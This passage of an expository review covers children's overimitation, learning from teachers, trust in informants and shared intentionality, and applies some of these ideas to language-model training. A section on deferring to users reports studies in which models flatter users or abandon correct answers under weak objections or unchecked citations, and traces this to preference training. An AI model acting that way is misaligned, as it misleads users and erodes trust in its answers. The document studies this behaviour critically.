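Most of the early studies took place in affluent cities, where adults often teach children by showing and explaining. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, compared children from Brisbane with children from remote Bushman communities in southern Africa. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Copycats and Culture*, the two psychologists expected overimitation to be a product of Western parenting, since adults in many indigenous communities give much less explicit instruction. Nielsen and Tomaselli found it in both groups, regardless of the child's age, the place of testing or whether the child knew the adult. *Where Culture Takes Hold*, by Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues, extended the comparison to Aboriginal children in remote parts of Australia, who also overimitated.

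Aka hunter-gatherer children in the Central African Republic are at least one exception. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study in which these children showed almost no overimitation between the ages of four and seven. Aka adults did overimitate, and so did neighbouring Ngandu children of the same age. Explicit teaching therefore does not seem necessary for overimitation, but something about how children grow up affects when it begins.

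### Three explanations

Lyons and colleagues think that children copy a useless step because they believe it is needed. Many things children must learn to use have hidden workings. A child who takes every deliberate action as a sign of some hidden connection will learn quickly about light switches and remote controls, but will occasionally make a mistake about a box whose workings are in plain view. If this is right, she should copy the step even when she is alone and in a hurry, but stop when it could not possibly have an effect or when she sees somebody succeed without it.

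Malinda Carpenter and Harriet Over emphasise affiliation, the wish to be like another person and get on with them. On this view, a child can copy a step while knowing it is useless. How much she copies should depend on who showed her the step and who is in the room, and she would have no particular reason to mind if somebody else left it out.

Ben Kenward and colleagues proposed in 2011 that children think the demonstration shows them a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) developed this idea by asking what the child thinks the activity is. Suppose an adult taps a box with a stick, opens its door and takes out a sweet. If the child thinks the activity is getting the sweet, the tap doesn't help and she can skip it. But if she thinks the activity is tapping, opening and taking together, skipping the tap means doing it wrong. Keupp and colleagues compare this to kicking an object across a room,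 which is an inefficient way to tidy up but part of the game in football. If children are learning a norm, they should copy more when the adult presents the action as a convention, and they should object when somebody else skips a step.

### What the experiments decide

The best evidence for a mistaken causal belief comes from another of Lyons and colleagues' objects, which had two halves. The adult did something useless to one half and took the toy out of the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. When a gap separated them, children performed it no more often than those who had seen no demonstration. Children who copied for the sake of copying would have copied in both cases. Similarly, in a study that Hoehl and colleagues review, five-year-olds alone with a box copied clapping, or tapping a tool against the hand, less often than pressing the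 box's own levers and buttons. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) reports more copying when the adult used the same tool for the useless and the useful step, which makes the two steps harder to judge separately.

But a false belief cannot be the whole explanation. When Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform each step, the children could explain the necessary step, but many did not know why they would perform the unnecessary one. In another experiment, children copied useless actions even though the adult performed them after the reward was out. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used simple, familiar objects that the children should have understood. Sixty-two percent still overimitated at least once, and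 older children did so more. Children who copied a step also rated it as sillier than those who did not, although the ratings came afterwards, so some may have discovered how silly it was by doing it. Overimitation generally increases with age. On a clear box like Horner and Whiten's, children just under two copied almost none of the useless steps and adults copied nearly all of them, so a poor understanding of the box is unlikely to be the cause.

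Whether children copy useless steps depends partly on who is present. Nielsen and Blank had two adults open a container, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children included the useless steps if the adult who had performed them stayed. These children had just seen that the steps were unnecessary, so they were probably adjusting to the person in front of them.

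Affiliation is a weaker explanation for copying when there is nobody to affiliate with. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten and colleagues placed a transparent puzzle box at a zoo. An apparent fellow visitor opened it once, with useless steps, and moved away. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box copied those steps, unaware that they were in an experiment. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), children copied kind and unkind adults equally at first, and favoured the kind ones only once they knew that the task had more than one solution.

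The norm account predicts that the way an action is presented affects how closely children copy it, and experiments support this. In experiments by Herrmann and colleagues in 2013, children copied more faithfully when the demonstration looked like a ritual, for instance because several people did the same thing in the same way, or when an adult described it as a convention. In a related study, preschoolers copied actions more closely when the objects ended up exactly as they had started than when the actions produced a change. It is hard to see how the children could have thought these actions were needed for a result, since the actions had no visible result.

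In 2016 Keupp and colleagues tested whether children weigh a useless step against its cost. An adult introduced a sequence of actions either as a convention, along the lines of "this is how daxing is done", or simply as a way to open a box. For some children the useless step also destroyed something valuable that belonged to the experimenter. Preschoolers copied the step less when it did this damage. They still copied it more after hearing that it was a convention than after hearing that it was a way to open the box. (Language-model agents went on copying pointless habits even under a penalty in an experiment by Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*.)

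Children are less likely to copy a useless step when it would destroy the experimenter's property, which is evidence against the idea that they copy automatically. It is only weak evidence against the idea that they copy to affiliate with her, because someone who wants to get on with her has a good reason not to destroy her property. The difference between the two introductions is harder for the affiliation view to explain. So is the finding that children criticise a puppet for skipping a useless step, chiefly when they have learned the step as a convention.

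Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the findings, and the evidence supports this conclusion. Norms best explain the effects of ritual and wording, and copying after the reward is out. Causal uncertainty is needed to explain why children who are alone ignore steps that could not touch the reward. Many children may not have decided whether a step "might do something" or is just "how people do it", and either belief leads them to copy it.

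### Poisonous roots

Outside the laboratory, learners often cannot see whether a step matters. Bitter cassava, a staple root in parts of the tropics, contains compounds that release cyanide. In parts of the Colombian Amazon, cooks scrape, grate and wash the root, then leave the pulp for two days before baking it. Grating breaks open the plant's cells and frees the cyanide, which escapes during the later steps. Boiling alone removes much of the bitterness and can prevent immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide may damage the nerves and the thyroid over months or years. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this case to argue that people can benefit from a tradition without knowing why it works.

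A girl who learns the method from her mother is in the position of a child with the opaque box. Whether she should copy a step that she cannot explain depends on a few quantities. Let p be the probability that the step matters to the result, and L the loss from leaving it out if it does. Let q be the probability that other people expect the step, and S what it would cost her to disappoint them. If c is the cost of performing the step, copying it pays when:

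pL + qS > c

Suppose nobody would mind if she skipped the two days of standing, so that qS is zero. If the illness would be fifty times as bad as a lifetime of the extra work, copying is still the better choice when p is above 1 in 50, so she does not need to be confident that the step does anything. In the experiments with clear boxes, p is close to zero, but so is c, because tapping a box takes a second or two. Even a slight chance that people expect the tap is enough to justify it.

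Skipping the step and eating the cassava would be a poor test if the poison takes years to act. She would probably feel well after a week whether or not the step matters, so by Bayes' rule feeling well should leave p unchanged. But if she does not know how slowly the poison acts, she may take her good health as proof that the step is useless. She could then end up worse off than someone who copies without thinking, even though her experiment was sensible given what she knew.

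Copying steps whose purpose is unclear can also preserve mistakes. Hoehl and colleagues open their review with the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members built wooden aeroplanes and radio stations in the hope that their ancestors would send them manufactured goods. They had seen Europeans do such things and receive cargo, but could not see how the goods were made. A practice's age is weak evidence that it works if every generation has copied it blindly, since a thousand people who all copied one person provide no more evidence than that person did. Age is better evidence if some people have left the practice out and their neighbours could see how they fared.

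Blind copying is therefore most reasonable when a step takes little effort, a mistake would be serious and slow to show, and the demonstrator's community has had a chance to learn from people who did otherwise. There is little reason for it when the demonstrator worked under a constraint the learner does not share, when conditions have changed since the practice arose, or when a quick, safe trial would settle the matter and nobody expects the step. Children seem sensitive to that last point. In studies that Hoehl and colleagues review, five-year-olds who had explored a container for themselves were less likely to copy useless steps later. When the first adult they watched used the efficient method, they performed none of the useless steps, and only some of them added any after a second adult demonstrated a longer method.

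## Instruction and trust in what one is told

A girl who watches her mother prepare cassava has to guess which steps matter. If her mother tells her the pulp must stand for two days, the girl can stop guessing, provided her mother is right. Instruction can spare a learner years of observation and some dangerous experiments, but it also makes her depend on her instructor's judgement.

### What counts as teaching

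Psychologists use the word "teaching" for several different activities. In scaffolding, an adult makes a task easier and the child learns from the task itself, as when a father hands his son the edge pieces of a puzzle first. In natural pedagogy, an adult addresses a child to convey general knowledge, for example that chestnuts grow on trees like this one. Instructed learning in Tomasello's sense, which he says begins at about age four, also requires the child to use the lesson later to direct herself.

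Moll (2017), in *The Transformative Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis*, gave four-year-olds a problem that calls for this kind of carry-over. A floating object lay out of reach in a narrow tube, and children could get it by pouring in water. Almost no child thought of this unaided. After a video that presented a hint as a lesson, 69% of children solved the problem in one experiment and 75% in another. In the first experiment, children who saw the same video without the teaching frame did no better than those who saw no video. The results fit instructed learning, though a child could have poured the water without instructing herself. They also cannot show that the ability begins at four, since Moll tested only four-year-olds. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes research in which children as young as three demonstrated games to help other children learn them, so some understanding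 of teaching probably comes earlier.

### Natural pedagogy

A learner normally needs many examples to learn anything general, because most of what she sees happens once, in one place, with one object. Csibra and Gergely, in *Natural pedagogy* (2009), argued that human communication can make one example enough. Someone who shows a child once how to open a milk carton teaches her about cartons of that kind. They suggested that this way of communicating evolved when our ancestors began using tools to make other tools, because an onlooker could no longer see what each step was for. They knew of no other animal that communicates general knowledge. Adult meerkats bring their pups dead or disabled scorpions, and intact ones as the pups become more skilled, but this scaffolds the pups' own learning and doesn't communicate general knowledge.

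On their account, infants are born ready to learn this way. They notice signals that someone is addressing them, such as eye contact and the sing-song speech adults use with babies. They expect the adult to then point something out, so they look where the adult looks. They also assume that what the adult conveys holds generally.

Six-month-olds followed a woman's gaze to an object only if she had first made eye contact with them or spoken to them in the sing-song voice adults use with babies. Evidence that children assume they are being told something general comes from 18-month-olds. When someone addressed them while reacting to an object with pleasure or disgust, they expected other people to feel the same way about it. When the person was not addressing them, they treated the reaction as that person's own taste.

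The theory also offers an explanation for why infants who have repeatedly seen an adult hide a toy under one container tend to keep searching there after watching the adult hide it under another. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe an experiment in which 10-month-olds made this mistake less often when the adult did not call their names or make eye contact. When the adult did, the infants may have taken the earlier hidings as a lesson about where the toy belongs. But an adult who keeps catching an infant's eye may also distract the infant from the containers, much as the blanket may have distracted infants from the lamp.

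*Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play* (Butler and Markman, 2010) tested how preschoolers generalise about a small block, called a "blicket", that picked up paperclips. An experimenter either said "Look, watch this!" and placed the block on the clips, or appeared to drop it on them and said "Oops!" He then gave the child ten identical-looking blickets, none of them magnetic, and turned away for a minute. A child who expected all blickets to be magnetic should keep trying to make them work. Four-year-olds spent 47 seconds trying after the deliberate demonstration and 25 seconds after the accident. Among three-year-olds, 8 of 16 tried after the demonstration and none of 16 after the accident.

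"Oops!" might have made the event seem like something to avoid, so Butler and Markman repeated the experiment with an enthusiastic "Wow!" in both conditions. The difference remained. The four-year-olds' times were 41 seconds after the demonstration and 21 seconds after the accident. Among three-year-olds, 12 of 16 tried after the demonstration, compared with 5 of 16 after the accident.

These experiments compared teaching with an accident, so the children may have responded only to whether the action was deliberate. In 2012 Butler and Markman added a condition in which the experimenter used the block deliberately but without addressing the child. Four-year-olds drew stronger general conclusions when the experimenter addressed them, whereas three-year-olds responded similarly to both kinds of deliberate action.

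Butler and Tomasello (2016), in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*, found that younger children could tell teaching from other deliberate actions, but only with help from a word. Two- and three-year-olds generalised more from a lesson if they had heard a name for the object, such as "doffel". Three-year-olds needed only to hear the experimenter mention a doffel in passing while tidying the table. Content also matters. When an adult pointedly showed preschoolers a sticker on the bottom of an object, they did not conclude that the sticker was an essential part of that kind of object. So children of this age do not automatically treat whatever follows eye contact and a friendly voice as generally true. These cues are not always necessary either. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to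 modulate the strength of normative inferences*, point out that children sometimes treat almost any confident use of a new object as the way to use it.

### Are infants born pupils?

In *Born Pupils?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the claim that children inherit a set of adaptations for learning from teachers. For each proposed component, including eye contact, baby talk, gaze following and rational imitation, she asks whether infants reliably show it and whether it evolved for teaching. The lamp and blanket experiments showed how much rational imitation depends on the details of a task. *The cultural evolution of teaching* draws on Heyes's review to call the evidence for natural pedagogy unsound, partly because infants attend to eye contact but do not consistently prefer a direct gaze to an averted one. It proposes that general sociability, without any special adaptation for being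 a pupil, makes infants receptive to teaching.

Anthropologists have also objected that many societies hardly teach at all. Csibra and Gergely reply that such reports use Western schooling as the standard. For instance, the anthropologist David Lancy concluded that Kpelle parents in Liberia do not teach their children directly, but Csibra and Gergely point out that his own book describes demonstrations, apprenticeships and feedback to children practising difficult skills. The main thing these societies lack is verbal explanation. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* adds that storytelling meets the definition because a storyteller addresses an audience and conveys general knowledge.

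The reply counters the claim that teaching is absent, but it does less to support the claim about infants. *Teaching*, a critique from anthropology, cites Robert LeVine's observations of Gusii mothers in East Africa, who respond quickly when their babies are distressed but rarely look at them or speak to them, even while breastfeeding. These infants receive few of the signals that are supposed to make them receptive to teaching, yet they still grow up to learn the Gusii way of life. If tests showed that they follow a stranger's gaze after eye contact as readily as infants elsewhere do, despite having so little experience of eye contact, that would be good evidence for an inherited sensitivity to it.

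Children can also make up for a lack of instruction by watching more carefully. Barbara Rogoff and her colleagues found that young children from Mayan communities paid more patient attention to what others were doing than children from industrialised societies did. Tomasello leaves open whether the two groups learn by different processes or by the same process in different circumstances, because few experiments have addressed the question.

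### Reasoning about a teacher's choice

A learner can treat a lesson as general, without any special adaptation for doing so, by considering why a helpful teacher chose those particular examples. Shafto and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically by comparing different ways examples might reach a learner.

In weak sampling, a speaker picks any object in the room at random and says whether it is a cat, so someone learning the word "cat" usually finds out only that something, such as a desk, is not one. In strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from the cats. This is more informative, because a similarity among the examples can then be evidence of what the word means. Suppose a room has ten toy dogs, two of them Dalmatians, and a speaker three times picks a toy at random from those that the word "fep" covers. All three picks are Dalmatians. If "fep" means Dalmatian, each particular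 Dalmatian had a 1/2 chance of being picked each time, and if it means dog, the chance was 1/10. One example therefore favours the narrow meaning by 5 to 1, and three favour it by 5³, or 125 to 1. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found that children and adults do apply a new word more narrowly after three similar examples than after one.

A teacher does better than either kind of random sampling by choosing the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right answer. The learner, knowing this, takes the choice into account. The model expresses this as two linked rules, where h is a hypothesis, d is the example and ∝ means "is proportional to":

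learner: P(h | d) ∝ P(teacher shows d | h) × P(h)

teacher: P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(h | d)

Each rule refers to the other, so one starts with what the learner would conclude without a teacher and applies the rules in turn until the answers stop changing.

A toy makes a convenient example. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy has one function or two, and she sees only one, a squeak. If somebody was fiddling with the toy, a two-function toy might show just one of its functions half the time. A one-function toy can never show more than one. The probability that squeaking is all it does is then:

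(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated the toy, and such a teacher would show only one of two functions a tenth of the time, the probability is higher:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

The figure of a tenth follows from the two rules. A child who has seen only the squeak puts the probability that the toy has one function at 0.67, and the probability that it has two at 1/3. If she saw both functions, she would put the probability of two at 1. A teacher with a two-function toy who chooses in proportion to these numbers will show only the squeak a quarter of the time. A child who knows this should raise her one-function estimate from 0.67 to 0.80, which gives the teacher more reason to show both functions. After three more rounds, the teacher shows only the squeak a tenth of the time, and the child's estimate is 0.91.

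The fiddler's figure depends on the assumption that fiddling would often have revealed a second function if there was one. If he had touched only the part that squeaks, his success would be no evidence about the other parts, and the estimate would stay at 0.5.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model by having people first play the teacher, choosing examples of a concept they knew, and then the learner, working out a concept from a teacher's examples. The model predicted people's choices well in both roles for three types of concept. People could behave this way without going through the model's calculation, since a simple habit of thinking "she would have shown me" leads to much the same conclusions.

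### When a lesson discourages exploration

The same reasoning implies that teaching can discourage exploration, because a child who is 91% sure that a toy does only one thing has little reason to look for more. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011) with a toy made of coloured pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection of the child's face.

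In the first experiment, an experimenter introduced 85 preschoolers in a science museum to the toy in one of four ways. She told some of them "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak. For others she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With another group she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. The rest saw no demonstration. She then told every child to try to figure out how the toy worked.

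In the second experiment, 64 children either received the lesson themselves, overheard the experimenter giving it to another child or to their own parent, or saw her make the toy squeak for her own amusement.

| How the child met the toy | Kinds of action tried | Share of playtime on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Complete lesson | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
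| Interrupted lesson | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| Lesson to the child | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Lesson to another child | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Lesson to the child's parent | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| Adult amusing herself | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children who had received a complete lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because it had the same eye contact and words, so those signals alone cannot explain the effect. It differed in whether the adult might have had more to show. The overheard lessons also support this explanation. A child who overhears a lesson for another child has good reason to think it covers what she needs to know, but an adult might need a different lesson. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that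 children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although they learned to make the toy squeak equally well.

Another explanation fits most of these results. A child might think the toy is for squeaking and that pressing other parts would be the wrong way to use it. She would then leave the light alone without believing that the toy has no light. Researchers cannot tell the two beliefs apart by counting the functions children find, but they might be able to by asking children whether the toy does anything else.

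The experimenter also misled the children by showing them one function out of four. A teacher who knew all four and had the time would have shown them all, leaving little to discover. The drawback of instruction is greatest when the teacher doesn't know everything there is to know, which includes every case where a pupil might find something nobody has found before.

Butler and Markman's blicket experiment seems to show the opposite, because teaching made the children explore more. The lesson in that experiment led children to expect something that turned out to be false, so they had a surprise to investigate, whereas nothing about the pipe toy contradicted the lesson.

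Teachers can largely avoid discouraging exploration. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found that teaching signals did not reduce preschoolers' later exploration if the children discovered how the toy worked for themselves instead of watching a demonstration. When a knowledgeable teacher asked four- to six-year-olds about a toy's function, they also learned it and still explored. The same question from someone who knew nothing about the toy did not have both effects.

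### Whom children believe

All of this assumes that the teacher knows what she is talking about. Suppose a child is 90% sure that the animal in a picture is a seal, and an adult says that it is not. If the adult is right 80% of the time about such things, the child's confidence should fall to:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

Suppose a child gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and an adult tells her it is false. If the adult is right 99% of the time, her probability should fall to about 0.08. If he is right only half the time, his opinion gives her no information and she should stay at 0.9. She needs some idea of how reliable he is to know how far to change her mind.

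Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris tested whether preschoolers keep track of how reliable speakers are in *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005). Children watched two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two then gave conflicting names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds asked the accurate speaker for help and accepted her answer, but three-year-olds showed no preference. When one speaker knew the familiar names and the other admitted that she did not, children of both ages preferred the one who knew.

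In later experiments by Harris, Koenig and their colleagues, four-year-olds favoured whichever speaker had been right more often, even when both had made some mistakes. Three-year-olds were selective only if one of the speakers had made no mistakes. They can evidently notice an error, but seem not to compare how many each person has made.

Three-year-olds are also oddly trusting of speech. In an experiment by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2010), an adult repeatedly told them that a sticker was under one cup when it was under another, and many kept believing her. When the adult instead silently marked the wrong cup with an arrow, children soon learned to ignore the arrow.

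Children also consider confidence and agreement when deciding whom to believe. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2011) found that five- and six-year-olds used both a person's accuracy and her confidence. Adults, but not the children, also trusted someone less if she had been confident and wrong than if she had been hesitant and wrong. In a 2009 study by Kathleen Corriveau, Maria Fusaro and Harris, preschoolers sided with three people who agreed about an object's name against one who disagreed, and later preferred a member of the majority to the dissenter. Trusting the majority is sensible only if its members reached their judgments independently.

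Societies also differ in how much children trust what adults tell them. Tomasello cites a review by Harris and Corriveau suggesting that children from some Asian cultures defer more to adults' demonstrations than North American children do, sometimes against their own experience.

### Examples that nobody chose for the learner

Most pretraining text was written for other people and later collected by developers, not written to teach a language model. Some of it, such as textbooks, consists of examples that someone picked to teach. But the training loss is computed the same way for a sentence from a textbook and a sentence from an argument about parking, and it includes no assumption about why the writer chose either.

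Fine-tuning demonstrations are closer to teaching, because developers write or select them for the model, but the loss is the same. Suppose developers want an assistant to offer users several ways of solving a problem, but run out of time and write demonstrations of only one. Training makes that one more probable and the others less probable, just as it would if the developers had left the others out on purpose. The children who saw the interrupted lesson did distinguish between accidental and deliberate omission. A model can also do this if its prompt mentions the interruption, but it does so by reasoning about the prompt, and the training procedure has not changed.

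*Pedagogical learning* (2017), an early attempt to build the distinction into an algorithm, studied how people teach regular expressions, which are rules for matching strings of characters. Their examples came in clusters. To teach the rule "any number of a's followed by one b", for instance, someone might give "aab" as a match and then immediately "aabb" as a non-match, which shows that the second b makes the difference. A learner that treats the examples as independent and unordered loses that information. *Pedagogical learning* gives a proof of concept for adding the missing reasoning to an existing algorithm.

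Evidence on how much machines gain from human teaching is harder to interpret. Hillier and colleagues describe a robotics study in which an agent trained on 70,000 human demonstrations did better than one trained on 240,000 recordings of other agents. This shows the value of good examples, but the people may have been doing the task well without adapting their demonstrations to a learner. In another study they describe, people taught other people, and demonstrating without explanation was less effective than talking. A teacher who talks can say which features of an example matter, which the learner would otherwise have to infer.

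### Deferring to the user

A language model also has to weigh the reliability of the text in its prompt, which may contain a news article, an advertisement and a remark from the user in the same stream of tokens. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them more than the evidence warrants. The seal calculation shows why a changed answer alone does not establish sycophancy. A model that assigns 90% probability to its answer and receives an objection from someone who is usually right should lower that probability. It is sycophantic if it changes its answer in response to an objection that carries little information.

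Language models can take a source's motives into account, but they do not always do so. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave models tasks from psychology in which an adviser had something to gain from the advice. The models discounted biased advice much as people do, and in line with a mathematical account of how one should. They followed that account much less closely with real sponsored advertisements, which contain much distracting detail. They followed it more closely again when a prompt drew attention to the advertiser's intentions and incentives.

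Challenges from users are a harder test. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three commercial models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%. The corrections don't show that the models judged the objections well, because a model that gave in to everybody would also correct many of its errors when the objection happened to be right. Rebuttals with citations produced the most changes from right to wrong. Citations are normally a sign of reliability, and the models responded to them without establishing whether they were genuine.

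In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) showed models two conflicting answers, either side by side or with one presented as the user's reply to the model's own answer. The models were more likely to accept the same counterargument when it came as the user's reply. Casual disagreement also swayed them more than a formal critique, even when the user gave no reasons. In a child, this would resemble agreeing with whoever spoke last rather than judging who is likely to know.

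These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since worked to reduce the problem, but its likely source is still part of how they train models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined the comparisons used in preference training and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A reward model that accurately predicts such choices will score agreement somewhat higher, and reinforcement learning will then train the language model to agree more.

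In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. A parent who corrects a child usually wants her to learn something, and the child can take that into account. A user who gives a thumbs-up is usually just reacting to the answer, and may like it because it agrees with her. If the model is trained on her rating as though she meant it as a lesson, it will draw the wrong conclusions about what she knows.

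## Shared intentionality: joint attention, joint goals and commitments

When a father and daughter lay the table together, each knows what they are trying to get done and knows that the other knows it too, so he only has to nod towards the drawer for her to fetch the forks. Tomasello calls the capacity and motive behind such activities shared intentionality, and thinks that apes lack it. A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up has no shared task with the model that developers later train on the rating.

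### What makes a goal joint

The idea of shared intentionality comes from philosophy. Tomasello (2025), in *Shared Intentionality*, credits Michael Bratman with working out the psychology of two people painting a house or cooking a meal together. John Searle studied whole groups, whose members can turn a piece of paper into money by collectively recognising it as money. Margaret Gilbert added the idea of a joint commitment, which entitles each partner to rebuke the other for not doing their part.

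For Tomasello, two people have a joint goal when each has the goal that they act together, and this is common ground between them. Something is common ground when each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, and knows that the other knows that she knows it.

Suppose two strangers are walking side by side to the station. Both want to get there, each can see the other, and they adjust their pace to avoid colliding. But they have no joint goal, because neither has the goal of walking with the other. *Meaning as mentalization* draws the same contrast between heading for one destination and walking together. Now suppose they are colleagues who would each like the other's company but are too shy to say so. Each has the goal of walking together, but neither knows that the other has it, so the goal is not yet joint. It becomes joint when one says "Shall we walk together?" and the other says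 "Sure".

That exchange also commits the colleagues to each other. If one of the strangers had gone into a shop, the other would have had no reason to complain, but a colleague who did so without a word would owe the other an explanation.

Most joint activities also involve different roles. In the account that Tomasello and colleagues adapted from Bratman, one partner may hold a box steady while the other cuts it open, and each plans her own part around the other's. Each has to understand both parts, as if watching from above, so that she can help her partner or swap roles with her.

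Bratman and Gilbert disagree about whether a shared intention always brings obligations. Gilbert thinks two people walking together already owe each other something. Bratman thinks two singers who agree to perform a duet could share an intention even if each reserves the right to stop at any moment. The disagreement affects what counts as evidence of a joint goal, because a creature with no sense of obligation might have one on Bratman's view but could not on Gilbert's.

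### Attention that both partners know about

Joint attention means that two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that both are doing so. Many primates follow another animal's gaze, but that alone is not joint attention. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, describes an experiment that he and Wouter Wolf designed to separate the two. A chimpanzee or a child came into a room where a person was watching a video. In one condition, the person looked at the newcomer just as the video began, making it obvious that each knew the other was watching. In the other condition, the person looked only after the video had ended. Children later chose to be closer to the person who had looked at the beginning, but the timing made no difference to the chimpanzees. The apes did respond to shared experience in an earlier experiment, where they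 stayed closer to a partner after watching the same video than after watching different ones.

Infants also care whether an adult has understood what they are attending to. If an infant points to a toy horse and the adult holds it up, saying "Oh, you want the cow? Sorry, I can only give you the horse", the infant often repeats the request, even though she now has the horse.

A chain of thoughts like "she knows that I know that she knows" can go on forever, and a one-year-old probably doesn't think it through. Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, suggests that a single loop may be enough for shared attention, in which the infant thinks about what the adult thinks about the infant's own thinking. Even this is demanding, and Planer sees little evidence that apes can do it. He therefore objects to a proposal by Tomasello and Iván González-Cabrera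 that shared attention arose when a human urge to share emotions combined with an understanding of intentions that all great apes have. If shared attention requires this loop and apes are incapable of it, they lack a cognitive ability as well as the urge to share emotions.

### Particular partners and whole groups

Tomasello places the beginning of joint intentionality, which involves particular partners, at about nine months. Infants of this age roll a ball back and forth with an adult, and if the adult stops, they try to draw them back in. From about 14 months, infants sometimes take the adult's turn for them. Tomasello and colleagues conceded that the evidence for shared goals at nine months was "less than fully compelling", since an infant could take turns without sharing a goal with the adult.

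Collective intentionality, which Tomasello dates to about three years, involves a cultural group, including members the child has never met. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* (Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2026) describes it as a scaled-up version of joint intentionality, with group norms in place of commitments between two partners. Two partners know things together from shared experience, while members of a group assume that even strangers in the group know the same things. For example, five-year-olds expect people who speak the same language to know the same music, more than they expect this of people of the same gender.

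Children also seem to understand commitments between partners at about three. Three-year-olds who have agreed to play a game are more likely to say something before leaving it than those who have not. Describing the activity as something "we" are doing has the same effect. They also protest more when a partner deliberately stops doing her part than when she does not know how the game works. If joint goals always bring obligations, which Bratman and Gilbert disagree about, then the evidence for joint goals begins about two years later than Tomasello says.

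Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, accept Tomasello's general theory but dispute its stages. Tomasello denies that one- and two-year-olds treat others as partners to whom they are accountable. Moll and colleagues reply that he requires too much before counting a child as relating to someone as a "you". Babies of two or three months already smile and coo at people and get upset when an adult keeps a blank face instead of responding.

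Moll and colleagues also doubt that three-year-olds think of themselves as members of a group. A child whose mother shows her how to prepare a potato may conclude that this is the right way to prepare potatoes, without thinking of it as how *our* people do it. A child may use a relative's foreign word at school and realize that it belongs to another language only when her classmates look puzzled. Tomasello's evolutionary account ties collective intentionality to competition between groups, but three-year-olds are poor competitors. In a race to fill a stick with beads, children younger than four or five did not see that they could win by taking beads from the pile their opponent needed.

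Some evidence points the other way. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds copied an adult's choice of teacup more often when she presented it as the custom of their own university group than as her preference. But the experimenter had just invited the children to identify with the group ("We are Duke!"), and Moll and colleagues point out that real groups rarely have such clear boundaries. The result therefore shows that three-year-olds can use a group label, but not how often they think in terms of groups unprompted.

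Moll and colleagues object, lastly, that the two-step timetable leaves little room for the change at four or five, when children can explain that somebody is acting on a false belief. Tomasello suggests that three-year-olds fail such tests because they have just acquired the idea of an objective point of view and apply it too widely. If so, they should do worse than two-year-olds, but two-year-olds fail the standard tests too. Three-year-olds also do better on tests that measure where children look or what they do. The evidence favours Moll and colleagues on this point.

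### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The best-known comparison of children with apes is a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, including Tomasello. They gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks tested skills like keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks tested whether participants could learn a solution by watching someone, follow or make a gesture showing where a reward was, or work out what someone was trying to do.

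On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. The gap was widest in learning by observation. Greater general intelligence would have put the children ahead on both kinds of task, so it does not by itself explain their social advantage. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills for learning from a culture. The social tasks measured how well participants read other people and learned from them, so they are only indirect evidence about joint goals.

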